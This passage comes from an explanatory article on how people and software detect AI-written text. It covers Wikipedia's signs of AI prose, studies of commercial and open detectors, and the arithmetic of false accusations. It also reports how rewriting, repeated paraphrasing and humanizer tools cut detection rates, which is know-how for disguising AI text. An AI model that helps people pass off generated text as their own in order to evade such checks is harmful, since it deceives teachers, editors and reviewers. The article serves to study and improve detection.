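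In the page's invented example of a vague connection, a model may write that "sources identified John Doe as being associated with leadership of ExampleCorp" instead of stating that he was its chief executive in 2017. A real draft from July 2026 said that the musician Hans Vermeersch "became associated with musical education" in a Belgian town, and only then said that he taught there.

Markdown and edit summaries can help a Wikipedia editor, but a teacher or journal referee often sees neither, since a printed essay has no edit summary and a word processor may have converted the formatting. The other three signs are in how the text uses evidence, and some may result from earlier complaints. A model that has learned to avoid praise and unsupported claims might write "associated with" because it is a weaker claim than "ran", and mention media coverage because reviewers ask for sources. If so,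 correcting the old signs helped produce the new ones, and readers who keep up with the changes will still find signs to look for.

The list can only cover AI text that the volunteers recognised. Lebleu's attempt to measure the whole problem had a similar limitation. According to Le Fil IA, she worked with Pangram, which flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 but only 15 to 16% in early 2026. The decline may reflect Wikipedia's new rules, or newer models whose text Pangram could not yet detect. Volunteers who notice fewer suspicious articles can't tell which of these is the cause either.

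Partly for this reason, the volunteers no longer rely on prose alone. 林 reports from the same interview that they also examine editing histories and check whether citations support the claims. They are suspicious of an account that posts five articles of several thousand words in five minutes, even if the articles read well.

### Human writing changes too

A marker also loses value when people start using it. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* lists "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "commendable" as words whose use is rising. Some of that rise must come from AI text, but a 2024 study cited by Wikipedia's editors found the influence of language models even in conversational podcasts.

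Other writers may do the opposite and avoid a phrase they have used for years because they know it looks like AI. Suppose again that a marker triples the odds of AI authorship, because 30% of AI texts and 10% of human texts contain it. If people pick up the habit and the human share rises to 15%, the marker only doubles the odds. If people avoid it and the human share drops to 5%, the marker multiplies the odds by six, provided that AI text stays the same. The marker then looks like stronger evidence, but the people who still use it are mostly those who never heard that it was suspicious, and a reviewer who relies on it will wrongly suspect them.

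Many signs of AI writing were human habits first. Leith, who has written a book on rhetoric, calls groups of three a mainstay of persuasive language and finds a run of them in the British politician Keir Starmer's resignation speech, including "politically, financially and morally bankrupt". Wikipedia's volunteers have noticed that models tend to replace a repeated word with synonyms. But the advice page says Italian schools often teach pupils to do this, so an Italian editor's English may show the same habit.

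### What to do with an impression

How much weight a reader's impression deserves depends on the reader. Suppose again that AI wrote one in six of the drafts an editor receives, so before reading a draft she puts the probability that AI wrote it at 17%. The error rates from the studies show how much a verdict of "AI" should change that estimate.

| Reader who judges the draft to be AI | Resulting probability of AI authorship |
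|---|---|
| Inexperienced reader, GPT-4o text | 18% |
| Average reader in the German thesis study | 24% |
| One experienced reader, humanized o1-Pro text | 67% |
| One experienced reader, GPT-4o text | 85% |

These figures are rough and come from only a few readers. The 67%, for example, depends on 11 wrong flags in 150 judgments of human articles. Still, even an experienced reader judging humanized text would be wrong about one in three of the drafts they flag. An inexperienced reader's verdict is almost useless. Inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experts, so reviewers can't tell from their own confidence which kind of reader they are. They can find out by judging texts of known origin, for example with the quiz that Wikipedia offers its editors.

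A second opinion helps most if the second reader forms it independently. If the first reviewer forwards the text with "doesn't this sound like ChatGPT?", the second verdict is no longer separate evidence. Each reader should also write down the passages behind the verdict, so that the writer can respond to specific comments rather than a feeling about the whole text. Russell and colleagues consider such explanations an advantage of human readers over most detection software. But the inexperienced readers also explained their verdicts, so a detailed explanation can still be wrong.

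An impression is enough reason to read more closely or to ask the writer a question. According to 林, the volunteers' guide recommends using suspicious sentences to decide where to check the citations, then looking at the article's first version and the author's other recent additions. Editors who are still unsure whether someone used AI can ask them. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* adds that the volunteers want a combination of signs before anyone concludes that a chatbot wrote an article.

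An impression alone does not justify a penalty. Under English Wikipedia's policy on AI text, editors need more than style to restrict someone's account, since some people naturally write like a language model. Most of the signs on the advice page are also not enough to delete an article without discussion. An impression can't clear a text either. The reader who missed every humanized article had done well on earlier models and had no way of knowing that the old clues had stopped working. Russell and colleagues didn't examine whether the articles were accurate, so their results concern only authorship.

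## What detection software catches after rewriting

Software can measure features that no reader would notice, such as how probable each word was given the words before it. In recent tests, commercial detectors caught nearly all unrevised AI text. After the text was rewritten, they caught anywhere from almost all of it to almost none, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

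### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run a finished text through it and look up how probable each word was. Detectors usually summarize these probabilities as perplexity, which is 1 divided by their geometric mean. If three successive words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models write by choosing probable words.

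Human text can also have low perplexity, for example when the writer has a small vocabulary, and AI text on an unusual subject can have high perplexity. The open detector Binoculars therefore divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions for that text are to another model. Fast-DetectGPT, also open, compares the words in a text with alternatives a model might have produced in the same places. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on burstiness, which is how much the surprise varies across the text.

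Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe in *DAMAGE* how their company, Pangram, builds one. Pangram collects human texts from before 2022 and has various chatbots write a counterpart to each, on the same topic and at the same length. It then trains a language model to tell the two kinds apart. Next, it runs the model over a large body of human writing, finds texts that the model wrongly flags, and adds these to the training set along with new AI counterparts. A classifier can pick up any difference between the two sets, including differences nobody could put into words, but it may fail on kinds of text that the training set lacked.

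Either kind of detector gives each text a score, and the user or vendor must choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Text that imitates an author

Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human-written texts were 495 passages by 99 authors, each about 500 words long and split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All date from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them.

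For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a new passage in the author's style, based on samples. Each model then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a short request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 passages of each kind. Epoch AI removed titles and headings to test the detectors on the prose alone.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
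|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a short request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of blog posts, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero had no false positives on the 495 human passages. Their actual false-positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because passages by the same author resemble each other. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction.

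The last row matters most to a journal referee, because each detector missed about a quarter or more of the passages there. The results also depended on which model wrote the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but 4 of Claude's. Each group had only 33 passages, so these differences are rough.

Pangram and GPTZero can also return a "mixed" verdict, meaning that a person wrote part of the text and AI wrote the rest. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because AI had written all of the AI passages. Twelve of Pangram's 30 misses were "mixed" verdicts. Counting "mixed" as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations to 6.1% and GPTZero's to 8.8%. Neither detector called any human passage mixed, so a reviewer who treated "mixed" as a reason to look closer would have caught more AI text in this test without wrongly suspecting any human writer. Real submissions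 are harder to judge because many are mixed.

In Epoch AI's test, detectors that were almost perfect on the models' default style missed a noticeable share of texts when the models imitated another style. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that commercial detectors respond largely to traces of instruction tuning. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing tools or manual editing, however, and imitation differs from rewriting because the model composes a new text.

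### Rewriting a person's text or a model's

To study the effect of rewriting, researchers need the text before and after, and need to know who wrote the first version. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages of 150 to 500 words. Four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own text. The instruction for both rewrites was to keep the meaning and change the wording, with no mention of detectors or sounding human.

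Perrone and Romano then set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts. The table shows the share of the other texts that each detector flagged. RADAR is a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing.

| Detector | AI text | AI text after a rewrite by the same model | Human text after an AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
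| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

Two older classifiers flagged less than 3% of every kind.

Most AI text was still detectable after another pass through the same model. Human text usually escaped detection after a single AI rewrite, although a model had chosen much of its wording. A rewrite has to keep the original's names, facts and order, many of which a model would not have predicted, and this may keep the text hard to predict. But the models also changed human texts more than their own, altering about 60% of the wording, compared with 35%, by a measure of edit distance. Perrone and Romano therefore don't claim that the origin of the text alone explains the difference in detection.

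The detectors can still tell the texts apart to some extent, which the low rates in the last column don't show. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.87 on the rewritten human texts but caught only 31% of them at the 1% false-positive rate. The detectors that did best on plain AI text also had the largest drops in performance after rewriting. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) found the same pattern in combinations of detectors. Those that included Binoculars gave the strongest results but lost the most under paraphrasing.

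The results suggest that after one round of rewriting, these detectors would flag the submitter in the Ostrey example who began with a generated paragraph more often than the other submitter. The detectors may be detecting some sign of who supplied the content. Missing the other submitter is a failure only under a rule that forbids AI rewriting.

Those percentages also don't apply to every detector. In Rajendhran and colleagues' comparison, Pangram 4 flagged 94% of human essays that an AI had rewritten. Perrone and Romano tested no commercial detectors and none trained on AI rewrites of human text. Their models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Newer models may be harder for detectors that measure predictability. In *Humanized but Still True?*, the November 2026 audit, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing on human texts that 2026 models had rewritten.

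### Humanized abstracts

Humanizers go further than the neutral rewrites in ARB. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each: a rewrite of the abstract, a rewrite that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract based on the article alone. The study ran all 2,568 texts, including the originals, through the humanizer and compared the detectors' scores before and after.

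Before humanizing, Pangram missed 19% of the AI versions of the older abstracts and 14% of those of the recent ones. GPTZero missed 44% and 38%, respectively. After humanizing, each detector missed at least 96% in each period. These rates cover only the 1,926 AI versions, because a detector is right not to flag a human original.

In the first set of figures, detection also depended heavily on the type of AI use. Among the older papers, Pangram caught 64% of the human abstracts that Gemini had only rewritten, but more than 97% of those Gemini had written from the article. It flagged none of the older originals. GPTZero caught 38% of the rewritten abstracts. Both detectors did much better on rewrites than Binoculars did on rewritten human text in ARB.

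The humanized texts were longer and used simpler words:

| Average over all 2,568 texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words of ten or more letters | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| Words from a standard academic list | 15.7% | 12.1% |
| Different words as a share of all words | 70% | 61% |
| Length in words | 180 | 229 |

Part of the fall in the third row may reflect length, since a longer text repeats more words. Long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher AI scores before humanizing, so losing some of them may have helped lower the scores. Karr and colleagues do not claim to know how the tool works, and they didn't check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

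Using a second detector would not have solved the problem. Before the texts were humanized, Pangram and GPTZero ranked them in a similar order, with correlations of 0.72 for the older papers and 0.74 for the recent ones. Afterwards the correlations fell to 0.10 and 0.19. The researchers also had GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose model, judge the texts. It still flagged 70 to 80% of the humanized AI versions, but it had also flagged 47% of the untouched originals from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

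Two smaller tests had similar results. In *AI for scientific integrity*, a May 2025 test of ten AI-written abstracts, a dedicated humanizer reversed nearly all of two detectors' verdicts, but asking a chatbot for human-sounding text did not. *Humanization of AI-generated abstracts in oral radiology* found that GPTZero's detection rates for humanized abstracts did not differ significantly from those for human abstracts. All three studies used abstracts, which are short and formal, so their results are weaker evidence about essays or encyclopedia articles.

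### Detectors trained on rewritten text

A company can respond to humanizers by training its detector on their output. Masrour and colleagues tried this in early 2025. They trained two versions of a classifier and gave only the second humanized text, which made up less than 1% of its training documents. They humanized both human and AI texts but kept the original labels, so that the classifier would learn to ignore the humanizer's changes and rely on what remained of the original text. They tested both versions on student essays, many of them written by people learning English.

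| | Trained without humanized text | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanized AI essays caught, default threshold | 73% | 97% |
| Human essays wrongly flagged, default threshold | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Humanized AI essays caught, both set to 5% false positives | 96% | 98% |

Retraining helped the detector catch more humanized text, as the first row shows, but the second row shows a serious increase in false positives. In a set of 600 essays, 100 of them humanized AI text and 500 human, the first version would catch 73 AI essays and wrongly flag about one student. The retrained version would catch 97 and wrongly flag 17. The last row shows that the first version could already catch 96% if its users accepted a 5% false-positive rate. Much of the improvement at the default setting may therefore have come from flagging essays more readily. Retraining might help more at a strict false-positive rate,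 but Masrour and colleagues didn't compare the two versions that way.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a humanizer can leave traces of AI writing. On the same essays, GPTZero caught 96% of the AI texts before humanizing and 35% after. The retrained classifier also caught 93% of the texts from a humanizer that the researchers built to defeat it. But they tested only the humanizers whose writing they judged best, and the one in the abstracts study was not among them.

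A detector trained to label humanized human text as "human" should classify a text by whether a human or an AI wrote the original, even if AI later rewrote it. That suits a teacher who wants to know whether a student wrote the essay, but not an editor enforcing a ban on any AI rewriting.

Later tests of commercial detectors give conflicting results. Pangram cites a study by Russell and colleagues in which Pangram's best model was 97% accurate on humanized text, compared with 46% for GPTZero, 23% for Fast-DetectGPT and 7% for Binoculars. The Decoder reports that in a University of Chicago comparison, Pangram remained mostly accurate on text from one humanizer, while other detectors did poorly. Turnitin (2025) announced in August of that year that its detector, which many universities use, could now detect text modified by humanizers, but the company's own claim is weaker evidence than an outside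 test.

The abstracts study is the strongest evidence on the other side. Pangram 3.2 missed nearly all the humanized AI text in that study, even though this version came out well after the company's retraining experiment. In August 2025, Pangram had said that it caught 90% of text from the same humanizer. In the November 2026 audit, however, seven commercial detectors mostly recognised this humanizer's output as AI, giving it an average human probability of only 13%.

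These results can all be correct, because the tests used different texts and both humanizers and detectors change over time. None of the later tests compared the same detector with and without retraining, so they show how well particular products worked but not how much retraining contributed.

### Why the results differ

The starting text explains some of the spread in detection rates. Binoculars caught 15% of rewritten human drafts and 83% of rewritten AI drafts, though the two may read alike. An average for "AI-rewritten text" therefore depends on how many of each the researchers included. A university whose students mostly use AI to polish their own essays should not rely on a detection rate for AI-generated essays.

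Detection rates vary by genre even when the model and the type of rewrite stay the same. Pangram flagged 92% of the recent theology abstracts that Gemini had only rewritten, but 70% of those in computer science. GPTZero flagged 58% and 36%, respectively. Karr and colleagues suggest that prose full of long academic words gets higher detection scores, while text full of symbols and numbers gets lower ones. Formal vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors in Epoch AI's test missed more imitations of scientific writing than of fiction.

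A detector's name doesn't identify which version a researcher tested. The abstracts study used Pangram 3.2, Epoch AI used 3.3.2, and Rajendhran and colleagues used version 4. Epoch AI points out that companies can update their detectors without notice. Humanizers change too. A teacher who reads about a detector one term may be using a different version the next.

Length probably matters as well. The abstracts averaged 180 words before humanizing, while Epoch AI's passages ran to about 500. But the two sets of texts also came from different models and genres, so comparing the studies can't show how much of the difference in results is due to length.

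The same detector can catch more or fewer of the same texts depending on its threshold. In Masrour and colleagues' test, GPTZero caught 35% of the humanized essays at its default setting, where it wrongly flagged 1.5% of human essays. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, it caught 60%. The threshold mattered less in the abstracts study. Moving Pangram's from 0.4 to 0.6 raised its miss rate on recent AI versions that had not yet been humanized from 10.5% to 13.8%, because most scores were near 0 or 1.

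Turnitin gives up some detection to avoid false accusations. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company does not report AI writing below 20% and tests to keep false positives under 1%. A lightly revised essay might therefore get no score even if the software flagged part of it, so a missing score does not prove that a student worked without AI.

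### One rewrite and many

The evidence on a single rewrite is fairly good. When a model does a plain rewrite of its own text, detectors that work on the original usually still work on the rewrite. When it rewrites a person's text, the open detectors miss most of the rewrites, while Pangram flags most of them. One pass through a humanizer can defeat current commercial detectors almost completely, as it did with the abstracts, but results for one tool and genre don't predict results for others.

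Much less is known about several rewrites in a row. Perrone and Romano left them out of their test. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had Mistral 7B, an older open model, rewrite AI texts three times to make them sound more human. A classifier flagged all of the texts before the rewriting and 95% after the third round.

The same classifier also wrongly flagged 76% of human scientific abstracts, so that result is weak evidence that traces of AI survive repeated rewriting. The two rates differ by only 19 points, and even that comparison is rough because the AI texts came from a wider range of genres. When Creanga and Dinu raised the threshold enough to avoid flagging any human abstract, the classifier caught just 1.2% of AI texts. It seems to have responded largely to formal writing, which makes it a poor measure of what three rewrites removed.

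The rewrites moved further from human writing in one way: they repeated verbs less. In an average AI text, 77% of the verbs were distinct before rewriting and 92% afterwards, compared with 57% in an average human text. This somewhat supports the idea that each revision can add new clues while removing old ones. But the rewritten texts were also much shorter, with about 18 verbs each instead of 50, and a shorter text has less room to repeat a verb.

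By contrast, *Evading AI Essay Detection Through Iterative Adversarial Refinement* (2026) reports that repeated refinement brought one detector's accuracy on language-test essays close to chance.

Repeated rewriting can also change the meaning of a person's text. *PADBen* (2025) measured the difference in meaning between human texts and successive AI paraphrases of them, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference grew from 0.085 to 0.134 as the paraphrasing continued, so a writer who has had her draft polished five times has a reason to compare the last version with the first. These figures don't show whether the later versions were easier or harder to detect.

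No model in these experiments answered a reviewer's objections to particular claims. Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its content, whereas a reviewer may have a submitter delete a conclusion, find a better source or add a missing fact. The results in ARB suggest that detectors may respond partly to who supplied the content. If they do, those changes could affect detection differently from another round of paraphrasing.

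## What a detector's verdict proves about one text

Detection rates after rewriting range from almost 100% to almost zero, but a reviewer usually has one text and one verdict. How much that verdict proves depends on the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate (the share of all submitted texts that AI wrote).

The detector's own score can't replace this calculation. A score of "87% AI" doesn't mean there is an 87% chance that AI wrote the essay, because it doesn't account for how many of this teacher's students use AI. Detectors' scores don't even share a common scale, as the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) point out in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*.

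### A thousand submissions

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 160 and students wrote 840. Its detector wrongly flags 1% of the student-written essays, or about 8. The table gives the results for three detection rates. The highest rate is typical of commercial detectors on unrevised AI text, and the lower two could occur if many students rewrote their AI text.

| Detection rate | Essays flagged | Flags that are right | AI essays that pass | AI share of the essays that pass |
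|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 167 | 95% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 88 | 90% | 80 | 9% |
| 20% | 40 | 79% | 128 | 13% |

In the middle row, for example, the detector catches 80 AI essays and wrongly flags 8.4 human ones on average, so 80 of its 88.4 flags are correct. It passes the other 911.6 essays, 80 of which are AI-written.

Before anyone runs the detector, each essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written. If the detector catches 99% of AI essays, a pass lowers that chance to 0.2%, which nearly clears the student. If rewriting cuts the detection rate to 20%, a pass lowers the chance only to 13%, so the teacher learns little from it. A flag is still much more informative at that rate, since it is right about four times in five.

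Likelihood ratios, where 1 means no evidence, explain the difference. A flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. This gives 99, 50 and 20 for the three rows, all of which are strong evidence. A pass multiplies the odds by the share of AI essays that pass divided by the share of human essays that pass, which gives about 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8.

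An average detection rate also doesn't show which AI users get caught. Suppose 80 of the 160 AI users handed in the model's first draft, and the detector catches 99% of those. The other 80 rewrote theirs until the detector flagged only 1%, the same rate as for human essays. The detector still catches 50% overall, but about 79 of its 88 flags fall on students who handed in first drafts, 8 on students who wrote their own essays, and on average fewer than one on a student who rewrote. A university that punishes every flagged student would punish about ten innocent students for each one who rewrote an AI draft.

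The results also depend on the base rate. If AI wrote 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would wrongly flag about 10 of the 980 human ones. Two-thirds of its flags would then be right at a 99% detection rate, and fewer than a third at a 20% detection rate. The false-positive rate can also vary between writers. For a student whose natural style sets off the detector 5% of the time, a flag in the first row would be right 79% of the time instead of 95%.

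### When the number of flags falls

The same arithmetic applies to counts of AI text, such as Lebleu's figures for new Wikipedia articles and drafts. Pangram flagged about 20% of them in late 2025 and 15 or 16% in early 2026. Converting these figures into the share that AI wrote requires a correction for both kinds of error:

AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

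With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99%, the late 2025 figure becomes 19.4%. For early 2026, the result depends on how well the detector worked by then. The table uses a flagged share of 15.5%.

| Detection rate in early 2026 | AI share of new articles and drafts |
|---|---|
| 99% | 15% |
| 76% | 19%, the same as in late 2025 |
| 50% | 30% |

The falling count could mean that AI text became rarer, stayed as common or became much more common. Newer models alone probably didn't lower the detection rate to 76%, since Pangram missed none of the unrevised text in Epoch AI's June 2026 test, though that test didn't include encyclopedia articles. The count could have fallen this far without any decline in AI text only if a large share of contributors had started disguising it within a few months. Some real decline seems more likely, but nobody has published the detection rate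 needed to confirm this.

Wikipedia's rules could have caused a real decline. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors banned AI-generated content in all articles in March 2026. The ban probably came too late to explain much of a fall in early 2026. An earlier guideline, which covered only new articles that AI generated from scratch, is a more plausible cause.

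Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports a similar decline. The share of its students' text that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. The fall began when the organisation introduced new guidance and started emailing participants whose text Pangram had flagged. Some students probably stopped pasting in chatbot text, as the organisation intended. But students could also learn from these emails which drafts Pangram had flagged, so others may have learned to rewrite chatbot text to avoid detection. The organisation acknowledges that it has no good way to assess how much AI text Pangram misses.

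*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. These estimates correct for the detector's errors and for the mix of pages in the sample. The uncorrected count was substantially higher, including for the years before chatbots were widely available.

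Correcting for false flags matters most when AI text is rare. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles. If the 1% rate also held for new human articles, nearly a fifth of those flags could have been false. An organisation that wants to track AI use over time should therefore retest its detector before each count on texts of known origin, including AI texts rewritten with current tools.

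### Limiting false accusations before choosing a detector

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first set a policy cap, which is the highest rate of false accusations they can accept. For example, an institution might let a detector flag at most 0.5% of human texts. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector meets the cap on a sample of human writing, and compares how much AI text each one misses at that setting. This is fairer than using the same threshold for every detector, because a threshold of 0.7 can be strict for one and lenient for another.

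The test of the approach used 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table gives the error rates of three commercial detectors and one open detector, RoBERTa, when a score of at least 0.5 counted as AI.

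| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little AI text only because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai's weak results are partly due to the 0.5 threshold. When Jabarian and Imas instead chose the best threshold for each detector and genre, Originality.ai's miss rate fell to 5% or less. But they chose those thresholds using the same passages they scored, so results on new texts will probably be somewhat worse. Their method also gives false accusations and missed AI texts the same weight, which few universities would accept.

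They then ran every AI passage through the humanizer StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages but missed slightly more of the short ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the short ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. Pangram's near-total failure on humanized abstracts involved a different humanizer.

Under the strictest cap, which allowed one false flag per 10,000 human texts, Pangram missed only about 1% of the AI text from most models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly at that level and much better when the cap was raised to 1%. However, 1,992 human passages are too few to test a cap of 1 in 10,000. A detector that flags none of them could still wrongly flag about 0.15% of human texts overall, 15 times the cap. A researcher would need about 30,000 human texts with no false flags to confirm the lower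 rate.

For the university with 840 human essays, a 1% cap on the false positive rate allows about 8 false accusations, and a 0.5% cap about 4. To average no more than one, it needs a cap of about 0.12%. It should also set a minimum length for the texts it checks, because on passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human texts and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre.

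Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict cap for education because it would also protect students who use AI only to correct their grammar. But that protection depends on how detectors treat polished text, which a cap measured on unaided human writing doesn't test.

### Rules that allow polishing but forbid generation

Many conferences and journals let people use a model to improve their wording but not to supply the content. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can enforce such a rule. They started with 3,499 reviews of scientific papers from 2013 to 2017, before ChatGPT. Several models polished these reviews, expanded their key points into new reviews, or wrote reviews from the papers alone. With humanized versions, this came to 50,156 reviews.

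The table shows the share of texts that Pangram and GPTZero labelled "AI", rather than "mixed" or "human", in the harder part of the test, which used a wider range of models and instructions.

| What the model did | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the review from the paper and basic instructions | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Wrote it with additional advice on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
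| Polished a person's review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 0% | 1.0% |

The fourth row consists entirely of false accusations under a rule that allows polishing. If the university had such a rule and half of its 840 honest students polished their essays, about 13 of the 170 flags expected at Pangram's rates would fall on students who had followed the rule. The risk also depends on which model the students used. Pangram labelled as "AI" 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. For GPTZero, the range was 1.3% to 9.2%.

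Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after minor corrections, far above Pangram's 3.1% rate for polished reviews in this study. The two studies used different versions of the detector and different kinds of text. Part of the gap may also come from how they treated the middle label, "mixed". If "mixed" counts as a flag, the rate in this study rises from 3.1% to about 25%. An institution that allows polishing therefore has to decide how its rule treats "mixed" before looking at any results.

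Under a total ban, polished reviews are violations, and a "mixed" verdict counts against the reviewer. Pangram would still miss the 75% of polished reviews that it labelled "human", while GPTZero would miss 10.5%. Saha and colleagues conclude that a total ban is easier to enforce than a rule that permits polishing, especially when reviewers use humanizers. But a total ban forbids help that many institutions want to allow, such as language correction for people writing in a second language.

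Humanizing AI-polished text can make a detector more likely to label it "AI". Saha and colleagues imagined a cautious reviewer who polishes her own draft with AI and then humanizes it to avoid a false flag. GPTZero labelled 3% of such reviews "AI" before humanizing and 66% afterwards, while Pangram's rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. For fully generated reviews, humanizing reduced Pangram's share of "AI" labels from 100% to 45%, with another 48% labelled "mixed". An institution that acts only on "AI" labels would miss more than half of these humanized reviews.

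Polishing can also turn into generation without the writer noticing. Models sometimes added content when the reviewer attached the paper, didn't tell the model to preserve the draft's content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Pangram labelled about a fifth of such reviews "AI". A flag on one of these reviews may correctly indicate added content, even though the reviewer meant to follow the rule. Added content doesn't explain the 3% in the table, because Saha and colleagues checked those reviews by hand and found no new technical content.

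Similar problems appeared outside peer review. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve detectors on their APT-Eval dataset of about 15,000 texts that models had polished to different degrees. The detectors frequently flagged even minimally polished text as AI-generated and struggled to tell light polishing from heavy. They were also biased against text polished by older and smaller models, so a student with a free or outdated tool may be more likely to be flagged than one with the latest model.

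Companies have started to add labels for AI-polished text. GPTZero says that its "Lightly edited by AI" label correctly identifies 65% of polished documents, which would mean that about a third get a different label.

Wikipedia exempts editors who have a model refine their own writing, "provided the LLM doesn't introduce content of its own", as Adair quotes the rule. A detector run only on the finished article has no draft to compare it with, so it can't show whether the model added anything. 林 reports that even a very high detector score is not valid grounds for deleting an article without discussion.

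Wiki Education staff remove flagged text from the live article and ask the contributor to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the contributor can do this for every claim, the text is allowed on Wikipedia.

### The claim that AI wrote 21% of a conference's reviews

ICLR, a major machine learning conference, allows reviewers to polish their reviews with AI. In 2025, Pangram claimed that 21% of the reviews submitted for the 2026 conference were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues argue that this figure is probably too high, because Pangram gives the same label to many reviews with substantial human input.

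False flags on carefully polished reviews can explain only a small part of the 21%. Even if every reviewer who didn't generate a review had carefully polished theirs, a false-flag rate of 3.1% would account for less than 3 of the 21 percentage points. Careless polishing, which lets the model add content, could explain more. If a third of all reviewers had polished this way and Pangram flagged a fifth of their reviews, those flags would account for about 7 points.

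Doubt remains about reviewers who read the paper, noted their main criticisms and had a model write them up. Pangram labelled more than 90% of such reviews "AI". The models wrote most of the words, since the key points averaged 163 words and the reviews 679. But a person judged the paper, so "fully AI-generated" is the wrong description. The 21% is better evidence of how often a model wrote much of the text than of how often reviewers had a model do the reviewing.

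Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% false-positive rate would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS 2025, another machine-learning conference, which had over 75,000 reviews. That would happen only if reviewers had polished every review with AI. If they had polished half of them, there would be about 1,125 wrongful accusations, still far too many for a conference to investigate individually.

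A long document can give stronger evidence than a short review. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for substantial AI use without sending them to reviewers. The organisers ran the detector Pangram on each paper in sections of about 100 words and looked at the share flagged. They also considered the authors' declarations about AI use and patterns in the submissions.

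Suppose a polished paper has ten sections and each has a 3% chance of being wrongly flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half are wrongly flagged is about 1 in 7 million. If the author's style makes the detector right or wrong about all ten together, the chance is 3%. Saha and colleagues' reviews were too short to show which case is closer to the truth, so they caution against applying their error rates to whole papers.

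## How to check sources, facts and synthesis in a rewritten text

A reviewer can compare a text with its sources without knowing who or what wrote it. She can do so in four steps, starting with the quickest:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it concern the subject?
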